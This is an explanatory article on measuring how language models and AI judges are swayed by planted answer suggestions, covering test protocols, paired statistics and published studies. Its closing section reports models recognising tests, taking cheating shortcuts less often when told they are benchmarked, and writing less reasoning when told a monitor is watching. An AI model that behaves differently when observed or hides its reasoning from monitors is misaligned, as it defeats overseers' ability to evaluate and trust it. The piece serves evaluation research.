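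Removing an anchor isn't always possible or desirable. It may be part of a document the model needs, or one of the model's own earlier decisions in a conversation. A previous label may also be good evidence, which the model would lose if the operator removed it.

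## How should a robustness test separate luck from resistance?

A robustness test should ask every question without an anchor, with a correct anchor and with a wrong one. If a model gains accuracy by luck, it does so only when the anchor is correct, whereas a model that resists anchors gives much the same answers in all three conditions.

### A protocol in eight steps

1. Record clean answers over several runs. Otherwise ordinary variation can pass for an effect of the anchor. For *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), researchers sent unchanged cases to AI judges repeatedly, and the judges changed their decisions on 4.0% to 8.6% of them. If a judge changes 8% of its decisions anyway, an attack that seems to succeed 5% of the time tells us nothing.
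2. Draw the suggested answers at random, without regard to the answer key. Otherwise the result partly depends on how tempting the hand-picked wrong answers are.
3. Give every question both a right anchor and a wrong one. This prevents a lucky match with the answer key from raising the score. The cleanest method is to suggest every option in turn. A cheaper one is to suggest the right option and one wrong option drawn at random.
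4. For numerical questions, place anchors above and below the true value, some near it and some far away. If every anchor is low, a model that marks work down whenever it sees a previous score may look as if it is following the number. If every anchor is close to the typical answer, following it can reduce errors.
5. Shuffle the answer options, but keep the suggestion attached to the same text. Otherwise a prompt that favours one letter may happen to suit an uneven answer key.
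6. Add a placebo prompt and, separately, an irrelevant number. The placebo shows how much accuracy the model loses to extra text that suggests nothing. The irrelevant number, such as a ticket number, shows whether any figure attracts the model or only one offered as an answer.
7. Keep the anchor's position and wording fixed, and change only the answer it suggests. Otherwise a weaker position or wording can look like stronger resistance.
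8. Run the final test on questions that played no part in choosing the prompt. Otherwise the winning prompt's score includes the luck that helped it win.

A test of a warning or other remedy should repeat every condition with the remedy in place, including the clean one.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a test has 200 four-option questions. The system prompt suggests the right answer to each question in one condition and a randomly drawn wrong answer in another. The table shows invented results, with flips counted relative to the clean condition.

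| Measure | No anchor | Placebo | Right anchor | Wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 120 (60%) | 118 (59%) | 168 (84%) | 72 (36%) |
| Harmful flips | – | 5 of 120 (4%) | 2 of 120 (2%) | 52 of 120 (43%) |
| Helpful flips | – | 3 of 80 (4%) | 50 of 80 (63%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Answers matching the wrong suggestion | 26 (13%) | 26 (13%) | 10 (5%) | 95 (48%) |
| Invalid answers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

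Across the two anchored conditions, the anchors produce 54 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones, and the anchor gap is 84 − 36 = 48 percentage points. The overall score hides this effect because the flips cancel out. The model gives 240 right answers out of 400, or 60%, the same as without an anchor.

A published result should include every row of the table. The flip counts show how many answers each rate is based on. The number of answers matching the wrong suggestion helps show whether the model is following the suggestion or being disrupted by it, as long as we also know how often the model chose that option without an anchor. In this example, that number rises from 26 to 95 while the model chooses the other options less often, so it is mainly following the suggestion. Invalid answers should count as wrong and also have their own row.

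Results for a remedy should include its clean accuracy, because a remedy can make a model more resistant to anchors but less accurate without them. A warning might bring accuracy to 57% with right anchors and 55% with wrong ones, a gap of only two points, but also lower clean accuracy from 60% to 56%.

### Testing whether the flips are more than chance

McNemar's test compares two conditions on the same questions. It ignores questions with the same outcome in both, because they say nothing about a difference, and asks whether the flips lean in one direction. If b is the number of harmful flips and c the number of helpful ones, the usual formula, as given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

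χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If harmful and helpful flips were equally likely, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For the wrong anchor in the example, χ² is (|52 − 4| − 1)² / 56, or about 39.4.

The exact version of the test, which treats each flip as a fair coin toss, is better when there are few flips. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. In the example, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 52 to 4 is about one in 90 billion. With five flips or fewer, even a completely one-sided result would not reach the usual 5% threshold.

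McNemar's test can't detect the influence of anchors when harmful and helpful flips cancel out. Suppose each of the 200 questions had received only one anchor, the anchors were right for half of the questions, and the model responded at the same rates. There would be 27 harmful flips and 27 helpful ones. The exact test would correctly show no evidence of a change in accuracy, even though 54 answers had flipped.

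To test the anchor's influence, we need to compare the right-anchor condition with the wrong-anchor condition. If the model answers 99 questions correctly only with the right anchor and 3 only with the wrong one, χ² is (|99 − 3| − 1)² / 102, or about 88.5.

### Resampling questions instead of runs

A result also needs a margin of error, which we can estimate with the bootstrap. We draw 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers to each question together. We then calculate the anchor gap for this new set and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these gaps form a confidence interval, which for the 48-point gap would run from about 41 to 55 points.

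Resampling individual answers would make the result look too certain. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, explains that repeated answers to one question aren't independent. In an extreme case, a model might answer the same 120 of 200 questions correctly in every run. Ten runs would produce 2,000 answers, but the last nine would add no information about how the model would do on other questions. Treating those answers as independent would give a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.1 percentage points instead of the correct 3.5.

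When several attempts share a task, as many of AJ-Bench's database attempts do, a bootstrap should resample whole tasks rather than individual questions.

Extra runs are still useful because they reduce the noise from a model's varying answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this "prediction noise" and separates it from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. In Wang's example, two typical models each have about 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 programming tasks. Their scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the comparison ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, and by 8 points if it takes this into account. Averaging many runs as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

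Testing many remedies also raises the chance of a false positive. If ten remedies do nothing and their tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. The *evalci* library therefore corrects for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired comparison to any number of models and also recommends such a correction.

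### Harm that appears without an anchor

Some studies test an anchor only on questions the model has already answered correctly. This can exaggerate the harm, because some of those answers were lucky.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of another 100. In one clean run, it gets about 90 of the first group and 30 of the second right, for a total of 120. If we ask those 120 questions again with the same prompt, it gets about 81 + 9 = 90 right. A quarter of the right answers have become wrong, although nobody has added an anchor. About 30 of the 80 wrong answers would also become right on a second run, but a study that repeated only the questions the model first got right would not count them.

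Taking the majority of three runs reduces the false harm in this example from 25% to about 17%. Researchers can measure the remaining false harm by repeating the clean condition with the same number of runs and counting flips the same way. If 17% of right answers flip in the repeat and 20% flip in the anchored condition, the anchor has added only about three percentage points.

### How many questions does a test need?

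The number of questions depends on the size of the loss and on how many answers flip. For a paired comparison,

questions needed ≈ 7.85 × s / L²,

where L is the loss in accuracy and s is the share of questions that flip in either direction. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level.

To detect a five-point loss when 10% of answers flip (7.5% harmful and 2.5% helpful), a test needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 314 questions. If 20% flip, it needs about 628, because the extra flips in both directions make the net loss harder to detect. With 200 questions, the smallest loss a test can reliably detect is about six points if 10% of answers flip and about nine points if 20% flip.

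Using different questions for the two conditions would be much less efficient, because detecting a five-point loss at about 60% accuracy would take roughly 1,530 questions in each condition.

### Separating help, harm and better formatting

Testing models without hints can show whether good hints helped or bad ones did harm, which comparing good hints with bad ones can't show by itself. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included a condition without hints in *Beyond Correct Answers*. They gave six models 48 pairs of photographs and asked whether a claim about the position of two objects, such as a cup being to the left of a bowl, was true. The claim was true of one photograph in each pair and false of the other.

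A hint after the question either repeated the claim's arrangement of the two objects or swapped them. The prompt included a warning that the hint described the question's wording rather than the image and might be inaccurate. Neither hint contained any evidence about the photograph. The table shows accuracy without a hint for three of the models, then the change in percentage points with each kind of hint.

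| Model | No hint | Repeated arrangement | Swapped objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.5% | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.7% | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.2% | +19.5 | +16.5 |

Qwen3 scored about five points higher with the repeated arrangement than with the swapped one. This gap came from the harm done by swapped hints, though without a baseline it could look like a benefit of accurate ones. A second set of 48 photographs showed the same pattern, with changes of −1.4 points for the repeated arrangement and −10.6 for the swapped one.

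In the second set, Ma and colleagues asked about a claim and its opposite for each photograph, so exactly one was true. With swapped hints in the standard word order, Qwen3 answered "no" to both claims in 49 of 96 pairs, up from 19. Each swapped hint contradicted the claim beside it, so Qwen3 may have been comparing the claim with the hint instead of with the photograph.

Llama's large gains, by contrast, came almost entirely from following the answer format more often. The models had to reply with A or B, and Ma and colleagues counted any other reply as wrong. Llama broke this rule in 55% of its replies without a hint but in only 18% to 24% with one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and Llama's valid replies were about 54% correct without a hint and 51% to 56% correct with one.

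GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly higher with both hints, although they had opposite meanings. The extra text itself may have helped, or the gains may be due to chance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no placebo prompt, meaning a neutral hint of the same length. Even with the same words, moving the question from before the hint to after it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy with the standard swapped hint from 80.7% to 68.8% in the second set.

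The team also tried asking where one object was relative to the other, instead of whether a claim was true. With one misleading hint, this change corrected 55 of GPT-4.1-mini's 192 answers but introduced 22 errors, raising its accuracy by 17 percentage points to 83.9%. That is slightly below the 84.9% it scored on the new question without a hint.

### Tasks without an answer key

An essay or a business plan has no official answer, so a test can show that a suggestion changes a judge's assessment but not whether the change is an improvement. When Brown and colleagues extended their work to such assessments, they measured how far each one moved from the assessment the same judge gave without a suggestion. This measures only the judge's independence, since the judge could also be wrong without a suggestion.

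Opposite suggestions are useful even without an answer key. If a judge gives the same essay a 4 after reading unfounded praise and a 2 after reading unfounded criticism, the grade depends on the remark. To measure accuracy too, researchers could plant known faults in otherwise sound work and check whether the judge still finds them when told there are none, though this covers only the faults they thought to plant.

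### Suggestions that are partly informative

A real reviewer's note is often right, so the best response may be to give it some weight. In the 200-question example, accuracy is 36% plus 48 points times the share of anchors that are right. If the anchors were notes that were right 80% of the time, the model would score about 74%, above its clean accuracy of 60%. But it could score 80% by copying every note, so it would be giving the notes too little weight. If the notes were right only 25% of the time, it would score 48%, below its clean accuracy, so it would be giving them too much weight.

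The same anchor gap can therefore reflect too much trust in one setting and too little in another. A test needs at least two sources that differ in real accuracy, with their track records stated in the prompt, and should check whether the gap is larger with the more accurate source. Brown and colleagues argue for a similar goal in AI judges, "calibration, not censorship," by which they mean that a judge should credit an earlier verdict only when its own investigation confirms it. That standard is stricter than Bayes' rule, under which a reliable reviewer's verdict would carry some weight even when the judge could not check the work.

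### Models that recognise a test

A model may resist a planted suggestion because it has recognised the test, then follow a similar suggestion in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, which examines leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

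Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It cites another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gave little indication of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

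One way to measure the effect is to tell the model about the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

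None of these studies tested anchors, but the same comparison would work for anchors too. Researchers could run the whole protocol with and without a line announcing a test, then compare the anchor gaps. A smaller gap with the announcement would suggest that ordinary tests overstate resistance when the model recognises them. Equal gaps would be harder to interpret, because the model might have detected the test even without the announcement.

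More realistic prompts would make tests harder for models to recognise. Researchers could take templates from real applications and change only the old label or score in them, rather than invent an emphatic expert. They should also rely more on the answers than on the written reasoning. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so a model that knows it is being tested may leave fewer written signs that an anchor influenced it.
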